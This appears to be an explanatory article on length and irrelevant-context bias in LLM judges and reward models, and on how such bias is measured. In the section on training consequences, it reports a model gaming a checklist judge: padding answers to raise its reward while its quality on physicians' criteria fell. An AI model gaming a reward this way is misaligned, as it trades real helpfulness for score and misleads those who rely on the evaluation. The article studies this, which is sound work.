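# Length bias and irrelevant-context bias in automatic judges, and how claims of reduced bias are tested

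## Automatic judges and what it means for one to be biased

An automatic judge, which Google calls an "autorater", is a language model that scores or compares answers written by other models. A chatbot developer gives it a user's question, one or two answers, and instructions on what counts as a good answer, and the judge returns a score or a choice. Many developers prompt a general commercial model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, to act as the judge. Others train their own judge, and some claim that it is less biased than the commercial one, as Google did in 2024 for its FLAMe judges. Two of the biases that come up in such claims are length bias, where an answer's length affects the verdict, and distraction (or irrelevant-context bias), where material unrelated to the answers' quality affects it. Researchers have described many others, including a preference for the answer shown first (position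 bias) and for the judge's own writing (self-preference).

Developers use automatic judges because most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words a text shares with a reference text, which works poorly for stories or instructions, as Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Human experts judge such writing well, but they are slow. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues had 51 practising lawyers rate model-written legal work on 30 tasks. About 3,000 ratings took 242 hours, which the researchers value at $48,500. By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 automatic judges in five weeks.

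Automatic judges work in two main ways. In pairwise comparison, a judge receives two answers to one question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In pointwise scoring, it receives one answer and gives it a number, say from 1 to 10. The two methods often disagree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, yet pick B when it sees them side by side. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two OpenAI models both ways on 29 tasks. On a ten-point scale, the two answers' scores differed on average by only 0.19 points with one model and 0.36 with the other, yet the same models kept picking winners in pairwise mode. Because a forced choice turns a negligible difference into a win, a cue too weak to move a score much can still decide a close comparison.

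Reward models are a third kind of judge. A reward model is typically a language model modified to output a single number instead of text, and developers use it mainly to train other models. It usually scores each answer alone, so some bias tests do not apply to it. For example, a note about "Assistant B" is meaningless when the model sees only one answer. The newest kind of judge, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found such models 37 times cheaper than prompted language models of the same year, so there will likely be much more automatic judging.

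### Bias as failed invariance

Suppose the question is which number is larger, 3.8 or 3.11. The first answer is "3.8 > 3.11", the second is "3.11 > 3.8", and the judge correctly picks the first. Someone could then pad the second answer to read "As we all know, in mathematics, 3.11 is greater than 3.8", which is longer but just as wrong. Or they could leave both answers alone and add a note to the prompt that the second assistant loves pasta with homemade tomato sauce. Neither change is a reason for a new verdict. Switching to the second answer because of the padding is length bias, and switching because of the note about pasta is distraction. The example comes from CALM, a collection of bias tests that *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced and that Lukassen and colleagues reran on newer judges.

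The general definition is a failure of invariance. Write $P$ for the prompt, $J(P)$ for the judge's verdict on it, and $g$ for an edit that leaves the quality of the answers unchanged. An unbiased judge satisfies

$$J(g(P)) = J(P).$$

For pointwise scoring the condition concerns the expected score, the average one would get from many sendings of the same prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(g(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)],$$

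where $s(x)$ is the score for input $x$. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, use this form and count any systematic departure from it as bias. The pairwise condition needs the same loosening when a judge's verdicts vary from one sending to the next: the edit should leave the *probability* of each verdict where it was. A single changed verdict, a flip, is therefore a symptom and no proof.

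Whether an edit "leaves the quality unchanged", as the definition requires, depends on what the judge is supposed to assess. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that evens out a text's tone, which matters if the judge has to grade tone but not if it has to decide whether a claim fits its evidence. Similarly, padding leaves an answer as correct as before but makes it less concise, so a judge that marks the padded answer down may be correct. CALM resolves this for its own tests by instructing the judge to ignore length.

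### Error, noise and human disagreement

A judge can be accurate on ordinary pairs and still be biased. Less accurate judges do tend to be more biased. Across eight judges on one dataset, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. But in tests by Lukassen and colleagues, a typical typed decision model picked the better answer 99% of the time on ordinary pairs, and only 42% of the time when the better answers were rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports accuracy on unaltered prompts separately from bias, and finds that strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remain open to several biases.

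Random inconsistency is a separate fault from bias. Yagubyan gave each pair of answers to the same judge 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. He shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so part of that figure may be position bias. Repetition reduces the noise, and in his data a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. But repetition doesn't remove bias, which pushes every run in the same direction. Qwen 3 8B, one of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when they repeated a prompt, yet its choices between first and second place were 19 percentage points off the even split expected without position bias. A bias test has to separate bias from noise, for instance by subtracting the flips that occur when the unaltered prompt is repeated.

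A judge can be unbiased by the invariance definition and still be useless. One example is a judge that ignores the prompt and flips a coin. If a hundred words of padding are added to answer B, B still wins half the time. The new verdict will differ from the old one in half of all cases, but it would have done so without the padding. This judge therefore has no length bias, distraction or position bias. A judge that gives every answer a 7 is also useless, and Chen and colleagues compare it to a thermometer stuck on one reading.

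Statisticians would call the coin-flipper biased all the same, since they use the word for an estimate that is off on average. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula. If a share $\theta$ of a model's answers is truly correct, and the judge passes a share $q_1$ of the correct answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of the wrong ones, then the pass rate one measures is

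$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

With $q_1 = q_0 = 0.5$, this equals 0.5 for any $\theta$, so a model that is right 60% of the time would score ten points too low. This kind of bias comes from error of any sort and does not require an irrelevant cue.

A developer who reports only low bias has not shown that the judge can tell good answers from bad. Real judges can show little bias and still miss many real differences. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave one judge strict instructions and 102 pairs of identical answers, and it never preferred either copy. Under the same instructions, it picked the better of two different answers only 58.8% of the time, with ties counted as misses. Chen and colleagues had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that changed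 only the wording, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed how far the claim went.

The third thing people mistake for bias is disagreement with human raters. Sometimes there is no single right rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, note that an answer's length may lead people to reasonably differ on how helpful it is. Human raters also respond to length. In 66.9% of comparisons, the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* preferred the work that the researchers had designed to be better. When the researchers regenerated the weaker texts to reverse which text in each pair was longer, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. They decline to call this a bias, since careful legal work covers more exceptions and so runs longer. But a judge can agree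 with people by learning to respond to length in the same way, and a judge perfectly invariant to length might agree with them less.

### Three yardsticks

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. We can't tell from this figure alone how much of this is bias, because the longer summaries may have been better. Finding out requires a point of comparison, and researchers use three.

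- **No change under an edit.** The tester alters one feature, such as length, and counts how often the verdict moves. This is the invariance definition put to work, and it is only as good as the edit: clumsy padding can make an answer worse in ways the tester did not intend.
- **A known correct answer.** The tester takes questions with an answer key and compares the judge's accuracy when the right answer is the longer one with its accuracy when it is the shorter one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as exactly this difference. No edit is necessary, but the two groups contain different questions, and longer answers also tend to carry more information, so length may get the blame for something that travels with it.
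- **The human preference rate.** The tester checks whether the judge favours long answers more than people do. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o departed from the human choice in 419 cases, and in 248 of them it took the longer answer where people had preferred the concise one. This treats people's own taste for length as correct.

These measures can give opposite results for the same judge. If human raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, partly because length impresses them, a judge that copies them exactly shows no length bias relative to the human rate. But padding an answer will flip some of its verdicts, and on questions with an answer key it will be less accurate when the right answer is the shorter one. A judge that flips a coin gets the reverse results. Padding doesn't affect its verdicts, and its accuracy is 50% whether the right answer is shorter or longer. Yet it looks biased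 towards short answers relative to the human rate, because it picks the longer one ten percentage points less often than people do.

The measured accuracy of real judges also depends on which labels they are compared with. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, came fifth on agreement with human votes but twentieth when the labels recorded which answer was correct. The scores on the human votes were close together, so some of the drop in rank reflects small differences in score. Even so, a developer who can choose the labels has considerable influence over the result.

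### What depends on it

Public leaderboards rank models by the verdicts of judges. If a judge favours length, a model can rank higher by writing more, and a developer who uses the judge to choose between two versions of a product may ship the wordier one even if it is no better.

The consequences are larger in training, where the judge's score becomes the reward and the model learns to produce whatever scores well. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on medical questions several times, with the same scoring criteria but a different judge each time. Its answers averaged 1,610 characters before training and between 3,016 and 4,742 afterwards, depending on which of four judges supplied the reward. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, a penalty on length reduced the average from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the model's score on a medical benchmark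 rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. The extra text had apparently not helped, though this comparison cut answers off at roughly 4,000 characters, which put the long ones at a disadvantage.

Longer answers are sometimes a side effect of how a judge awards points, and shortening them does not fix the underlying problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with a judge that added up points from a checklist. The model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on criteria written by physicians and not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. Cutting the answers by 42% did not change the score on the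 physicians' criteria. Adding up points had let the model make up for a missed decision with easy extra advice, which also made its answers longer. Grouping the same checklist items, so that the model earned points only when it met every item in a group, recovered about a third of the loss.

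## When a preference for longer answers is a mistake

A longer answer often says more than a shorter one, so a judge that prefers it may be right. A worked example, for instance, usually improves an explanation and makes it longer. This makes length bias harder to test for than position bias, because an answer's position has no bearing on its quality. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) argue in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that a judge should take verbosity into account, unlike attributes such as gender and race, which a fair decision ignores.

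Making all answers equally long doesn't establish whether a judge's preference for longer ones was a mistake. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the longer summary's share of wins fell from 74% to 57% once the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Before the limit, winning summaries were on average 13 or 14 words longer than losing ones, which is room for one more fact from the article. The limit removed such facts along with any padding, so the 17-point drop may reflect a reasonable preference for more informative summaries rather than bias.

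### Information, padding and format

*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) sorts the text of models' answers into the minimal answer, additional information, redundant information and conversational additions. If someone asks how long to boil an egg, "Ten minutes" is the minimal answer. "Seven if you like the yolk soft" is additional information, "so leave it in the boiling water for ten minutes" is redundant, and "Great question!" is a conversational addition. Additional information is a reason to prefer the longer answer if the reader can use it. Redundant text and most conversational additions are padding.

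They can be hard to tell apart. When two annotators labelled 500 answers from ten models for that paper, they disagreed mainly about redundant information, especially where it was mixed in with the rest of the answer. Test designers have the same trouble when they ask a language model to lengthen an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its length edit with a sentence on the benefits of exercise for the heart, the muscles and stress. The longer version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. It is much clumsier but contains more information, so a judge that prefers it is not clearly wrong.

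Longer answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold type, so a judge that seems to favour length may be responding to those. In 2024, Arena, which runs a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, estimated how style influenced its votes. For these human voters, length was the dominant factor and formatting had a much smaller effect. Such an analysis can separate length from bullet points because a program can count both. It can't as easily separate length from useful detail, because a word count includes repetition as well as new information.

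### The first tests

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, avoided the problem by adding text that could hardly help anyone. They took 23 chatbot answers to questions from MT-Bench, their 80-question benchmark. Each answer contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding anything new, and the researchers put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed if it called the doubled answer better than the original.

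Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three returned a tie when given two identical answers, so they were not choosing at random.

For Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, this is strong evidence of a mistake, because a list that repeats everything is worse by nearly any standard. The good result for GPT-4 is less informative, because two failures in 23 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 28%, and a repeated list is easier to spot than a wordy paragraph.

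Saito and colleagues also objected that tests of this kind assume extra text makes no difference to an ideal judge, an assumption that is hard to carry over from lists to ordinary questions. So they began with unedited answers. A small model wrote 100 answers to each of three writing prompts, one of them for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The researchers declined to call this bias, since the longer answers may have been better, and turned to human choices as a standard.

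For this they used HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between chatbot conversations, and defined verbosity bias as a difference between two rates of disagreement:

$$P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose the longer}).$$

A positive value means that the judge favours long answers more than people do. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. GPT-4 therefore disagreed with people 33 percentage points more often when they had preferred the shorter conversation than when they had preferred the longer one. GPT-4 had resisted the repeated lists, so its large bias here suggests that the list test caught only the crudest form of length bias.

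The formula uses rates because a count would also depend on how often people chose the shorter answer. *LFQA-HP-1M* has this problem, since it reports only how many of each judge's disagreements with people favored the longer answer. But Saito and colleagues concede that their single number omits a lot of detail, because it treats a two-word difference in length the same as a two-hundred-word difference.

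### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to find out why longer answers win. They split the quality of an answer, as a particular judge sees it, into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $z$ the answer and $e$ the judge. $D$ is *desirability*, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It covers things like correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition does not depend on length. $H$ is *information mass*, the amount of information in the answer, which they measure as conditional entropy. Roughly, this goes up when an answer adds varied content and stays the same when it repeats itself.

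The experiments used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares a model's answers with fixed reference answers. GPT-4 wrote both sets of answers and judged them. To vary desirability, the researchers told GPT-4 to write answers that were illogical, toxic, or full of trivia and tangents, while keeping the entropy about the same. These answers won far less than half of their comparisons with GPT-4's ordinary ones. So did an ordinary answer pasted three times, though its win rate was significantly higher when the much smaller Llama 3 8B judged instead of GPT-4. To vary information mass, the researchers asked for concise or detailed answers. The concise ones won 16.0% of the time and the detailed ones 65.8%.

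This suggests that length sways a strong judge mostly through what the extra words contain, which fits GPT-4's resistance to repeated lists. The split between entropy and desirability is less certain, because Hu and colleagues measure entropy directly but infer desirability from whatever entropy leaves unexplained in the verdicts. Pasting an answer three times changes only its length, yet it lowers desirability, which is supposed to be independent of length. The same problem appears with the longest answers. Answers of 600 to 800 words won 71.2% of comparisons with the standard references, while answers of 800 to 1,000 words won 67.0% despite their higher entropy. Hu and colleagues explain the drop by saying that excessive length reduced desirability.

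Explaining why a judge prefers longer answers doesn't show that the preference is correct. Entropy measures how much information an answer contains, not whether the user needed it. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of roughly 600 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. The long answer may well have had more information mass, but the question didn't call for it. The split justifies a judge's preference for length only where the added information is relevant, which someone still has to decide.

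To take length out of the comparison, the same researchers built AdapAlpaca. It has five reference answers to each question, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words, and the judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band. Twenty-five people who work in technology judged answers too, which allows a direct comparison. The figures are win rates for GPT-4's answers, in per cent:

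| Answers | People, standard reference | GPT-4 as judge, standard reference | People, matched length | GPT-4 as judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 55.4 |

With the standard reference, detailed answers did 50.8 points better than concise ones when people judged them and 49.9 points better when GPT-4 did. So on average, GPT-4 favored detail no more than these people did. Matching the lengths cut both differences to about 27 points.

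Matching each answer with a reference of similar length brings the judge's win rates to within about a point of the human ones, but it does so by removing the length differences that could mislead the judge. A longer style of answer then gains little from either padding or added information. This is useful for comparing how well models use a given amount of space, but it can't show whether the judge was wrong to prefer the longer answer. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which adjusts the win rates statistically instead of changing the references, can't show this either.

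### How much people favour longer answers

Other comparisons between people and judges give mixed results. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that converse by voice, measured length in seconds. People chose the longer of two spoken answers in 56.5% of comparisons and the shorter in 43.5%, a length effect of 12.9 points. The effect was 17.3 points for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three model judges. The paper's discussion gives 17.3 as the figure for model judges in general, but it is only Qwen's. Qwen's effect may not even differ from people's, since their 95% intervals overlap, and Gemini's was less than a third of people's.

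In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) found that people preferred longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. They collected about 21,700 comparisons of answers in ten Indian languages, with three people and GPT-4 judging each pair. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 picked the longer one about 60% of the time. People and GPT-4 both favored length less when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because the longest answers contained gibberish.

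Evidence that judges overvalue length is stronger for pairs of answers that people rate as equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested audio judges on pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, and found that every judge tended to prefer the longer answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues had people and models judge the same pairs, in which a model had rewritten one answer to be wordier. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time, and three commercial judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from the human choices on length and vagueness.

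These results may differ because the answers varied in different ways. In *PARIKSHA*, different models wrote the answers, so a longer answer could contain more, and people liked longer answers at least as much as the judge did. In the rewritten pairs, the answers differed mostly in wording, and the judges disagreed with people. A plausible explanation is that people mainly reward the content that usually comes with length, while models respond partly to the length itself. Models could have learned this from their training data, since Hu and colleagues examined 14 preference datasets used to train models and found that the preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones.

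### Whether a judge should copy people

The case for making a judge match the human rate of preferring longer answers is strongest when the judge replaces human raters in training. Saito and colleagues argue that it then makes no difference whether the longer answers really are helpful, as long as the judge and the person reach the same conclusion. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise say that an ideal model would choose wordy answers about as often as people do. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), AlpacaEval's developers at first did not control for length because people had shown similar biases. How much detail an answer should have depends on the reader, so no answer key can settle it, and readers' choices are the best evidence available.

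But people also make mistakes about length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants a model's answer with an explanation of varying length and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the content, which is common among chatbot users. A judge that copies such people will also learn to rate an answer as more likely to be correct when its explanation is longer.

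Measuring bias against human choices can make even a perfect judge look biased. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 50 of 100 pairs, and people choose it in those 50 and in 10 others where it is worse. A judge that is always right disagrees with people in 10 of the 60 pairs where they chose the longer answer, and in none of the 40 where they chose the shorter. Saito and colleagues' formula gives $0 - 10/60 \approx -0.17$, which indicates a bias towards short answers.

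Matching the human *rate* is also a weak requirement, because a judge can favour long answers as often as people do but in different pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues saw this with flattery, where their reward models chose flattering answers at nearly the human rate but disagreed with the majority of human raters in 40.6% of cases.

On balance, the human rate is a fair target for a judge that predicts what a particular group of users will choose, if the raters resemble those users. It is a poor target when the judge has to find the correct answer. If an answer key exists, there is no reason to use people's guesses instead.

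### Hard cases

Pairs in which one answer is clearly better avoid the argument about human taste, but each kind of pair catches only some faulty judges. The table shows how two judges that consider only length would perform.

| Pair | Better answer | Always picks the longer | Always picks the shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and padded, against wrong and short | The padded one | Right | Wrong |
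| Wrong and padded, against correct and short | The short one | Wrong | Right |
| Complete, against cut off | The complete one | Right | Wrong |
| Padded, against the same answer unpadded | The short one, or a tie | Wrong | Right, unless a tie is correct |

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). An older reward model based on DeBERTa was no better than chance at telling the concise correct answer from the wrong one, but it chose the padded correct answer over the wrong one at a high rate because the padded answer was longer. Several newer models instead penalised padding, which could lead them to prefer a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had selected training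 data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference to the reward between equally correct answers, so that padding never makes a wrong answer win. They do not ask for indifference to length in general. Their target seems right for maths problems. For an email or a travel guide, requiring that length make no difference between equally correct answers is too strict, because such answers can differ greatly in how pleasant they are to read.

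Liu and colleagues combined two of the other cases. When five judges compared a complete answer with a truncated one, they picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. A judge that only counted words would score 100% on this test, so the researchers also made 50 pairs of an answer and a longer version with more elaboration but no new facts. Three judges favoured the longer version, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude leaned slightly against it, at −0.12, but still chose the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time, a combination that word-counting can't produce. The scores of the three judges that favoured the longer version are harder to interpret, because elaboration can make the same facts easier to understand.

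Whether Claude's slight aversion is itself a bias depends on what padding should cost. Say that answer A is better than answer B in content by some amount $\Delta$, and that the padding in A costs the reader $c$ in time and clarity. A judge of overall helpfulness should choose A as long as

$$\Delta > c.$$

If two answers have the same content, $\Delta$ is zero and any penalty for padding makes the shorter one better, so a judge is right to mark down padding. If the padded answer A is correct and B is wrong, $\Delta$ is usually far larger than the penalty $c$, and a judge that picks B has penalized the padding too heavily. A padded answer that is better overall should lose some points in pointwise scoring but still win the pairwise comparison.

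The instructions can also set $c$ to zero. The CALM tests tell the judge to ignore length, so the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested made an error when they dropped a better answer because it was padded, even though the padding did make it more tedious. In other tasks $c$ is high. In the message about the baby's fever, for example, extra text can make the advice to seek care easy to miss. A developer who tests a judge for length bias therefore has to decide in advance how much padding should lower the score, and tell the judge. If the instructions don't specify this, one tester can count a lower score for padding as bias while another counts it as accuracy.

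## Ways of measuring length bias

Researchers test for length bias in several ways, and the same judge can pass one test and fail another. An invented example helps show why. For each of 100 questions with an answer key, a judge compares one right answer and one wrong answer.

| | Pairs | Judge picks the right answer | Judge picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer is longer | 70 | 63 | 63 |
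| Right answer is shorter | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 66 |

### The share won by the longer answer

The simplest measure is how often the longer answer wins:

$$S = \frac{\text{pairs won by the longer answer}}{\text{pairs with a winner}}.$$

One measure of length bias is the share of verdicts in which the judge prefers the longer response. It requires no answer key, human raters or edited text, so developers can compute it from verdicts they already have. People usually read a share well above 50% as a sign of bias. CoBBLEr, a 2023 collection of bias tests, bases its length score on this share.

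In the example, $S$ is 66%, but the longer answer is right in 70 of the 100 pairs. A perfect judge would have an $S$ of 70%, so this judge picked the longer answer slightly less often than it should have. If the longer answer were right in only 30 pairs, a judge with an $S$ of 50% would look unbiased but would be picking the longer answer far too often.

The baseline for $S$ is the share of pairs in which the longer answer really is better, but people who use $S$ usually don't know that share.

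$S$ also depends on which models wrote the answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four models summarised the same news articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons. One of the models, GLM-4.5-Air, took part in half of the pairings, and its median first draft was only 23% of the requested length. In those pairings the longer summary was usually the other model's. If a judge marked GLM's drafts down because they left out most of the story, this would have raised $S$ even if the judge had no preference for length itself.

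Another problem is that $S$ ignores ties. A judge that calls 80 of 100 pairs a tie and picks the longer answer in 14 of the other 20 has an $S$ of 70%. A judge that never declares a tie and picks the longer answer in 70 of the 100 pairs has the same $S$, though its preference affects many more verdicts.

### The accuracy gap

If there is an answer key, the tester can check whether length leads the judge into errors:

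$$G = \text{Acc}(\text{right answer is longer}) - \text{Acc}(\text{right answer is shorter}).$$

A positive $G$ means that the judge is more accurate when the longer answer is the right one, and a negative $G$ means that it favours short answers. In the example, the judge is right in 63 of the 70 pairs in one group and 27 of the 30 in the other. Its accuracy is 90% in both, so $G$ is zero and the judge looks unbiased.

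*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports a gap of 32.9 points for GPT-4o as a judge of answers to questions about images. The paper counted the answer that human annotators preferred as correct, so the figure depends on the annotators having been right. With a true answer key, $G$ has a clear advantage over $S$, because $G$ does not penalize a judge for choosing long answers that are correct.

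The two measures are closely related. Let $\pi$ be the share of pairs in which the right answer is longer, $a$ the judge's accuracy on those pairs and $b$ its accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \pi a + (1-\pi)b, \qquad S = \pi a + (1-\pi)(1-b), \qquad G = a - b.$$

A judge that always picks the longer answer has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so its overall accuracy is $\pi$. If $\pi$ is far from one half, a judge can get a good accuracy score from length alone.

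This is a real problem in RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models. The table shows how often the preferred answer is the longer one. It also shows how well a program would do if it used only word counts and whether the preferred answers in each category tend to be longer or shorter. The table excludes pairs of equal length.

| RewardBench category | Preferred answer is longer | Accuracy from word count alone |
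|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Chat Hard | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| Math | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| Coding | 35.7% | 64.3% |
| Safety | 41.9% | 58.1% |

The program would average 73% over the five categories. A reward model with a strong bias towards short answers could get an excellent score on the Math items without checking any maths.

The imbalance can also create an accuracy gap when the judge has no length bias. Suppose a judge gets 90% of Chat items and 70% of Math items right, whatever the lengths of the answers, and the test has 100 of each. About 86 items have a longer right answer, and 79 of them are Chat items. Of the other 114, more than 90 are Math items. The judge therefore scores 88% when the right answer is longer and 74% when it is shorter. This gap, about 15 points before rounding, comes entirely from the judge being less accurate on Math items.

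Computing $G$ separately for each category removes this effect, but only six or seven of the 100 Math items have a longer right answer, too few for a useful estimate. A test set has to balance length within each category from the start.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a test set in which length should be of little help to a judge. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions from exams, logic puzzles, maths competitions and coding contests several times each, and kept the questions that it got right at least once and wrong at least once. This gave 350 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. They took both answers from the same model to keep the style consistent, which should also make the lengths similar. They also removed answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their format, since a judge could have spotted these without reasoning.

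The paired answers in JudgeBench are similar in length, and a judge that chose by length would probably get only about half of the pairs right. This makes JudgeBench a good test of accuracy but a weak test of length bias, because a biased judge has little difference in length to react to. A good test of length bias needs pairs that differ greatly in length, with the longer answer right half of the time.

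Even in a balanced test set, the questions with a longer right answer may be easier or harder than the others. The maths test by Fein and colleagues avoids this by pairing each wrong answer with both a concise and a padded version of the same right answer. The reward model based on DeBERTa was right 49.5% of the time with the concise version and 83.7% with the padded one. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI showed the opposite pattern, at 81.2% and 56.2%. Their average accuracies are close, at 66.6% and 68.7%, so looking only at the average would miss that the first model strongly favours long answers and the second strongly favours short ones.

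### Regression control

Regression control, like $S$, uses unedited answers, but it is meant to remove the part of the result that length explains. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The original AlpacaEval ranked models by how often a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo preferred their answers to those of a baseline model, which was also GPT-4 Turbo. Developers could raise a model's score by asking it to write more. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1's score from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the 15.8% scored by the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

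The length-controlled version asks a counterfactual question: what would the win rate be if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's? To answer it, the researchers fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\text{sd}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

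Here $m$ is the model under evaluation, $b$ the baseline, $x$ the instruction, and $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ the lengths of the two answers. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The $\theta$ terms are the models' overall strengths, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ terms measure how much that difficulty affects each model. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts on model $m$ vary with length. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional word matters less than the one before.

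Suppose $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.8 and the two models are otherwise evenly matched. If $m$'s answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is $0.8 \times 0.76 = 0.61$ and $m$ wins with a probability of 65%. At three standard deviations the probability is only 69%. The length-controlled win rate sets the length term to zero and averages over the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

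In this example, that brings $m$ back to 50%.

The correction made the leaderboard much harder to game. The baseline model's win rate ranged from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. Across the models tested, the relative spread between concise, standard and detailed prompts fell from 25% to 10%. Asking for detail still raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%, about level with the June 2023 GPT-4 at 30.2%. Part of that gain may reflect better answers, because asking for detail can improve them.

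The rank correlation with Arena's leaderboard, which is based on human votes, also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the improvement could be due to chance (reported p = 0.07). A high correlation with Arena also doesn't prove that no length bias is left, because length influences Arena's voters too.

These results are about a ranking of models. The regression does not change the judge, so a developer who uses the same judge for training rewards still gets the uncorrected verdicts. $\phi_{m,b}$ is also an imperfect measure of the judge's bias, because it picks up anything else that varies with length in a model's answers.

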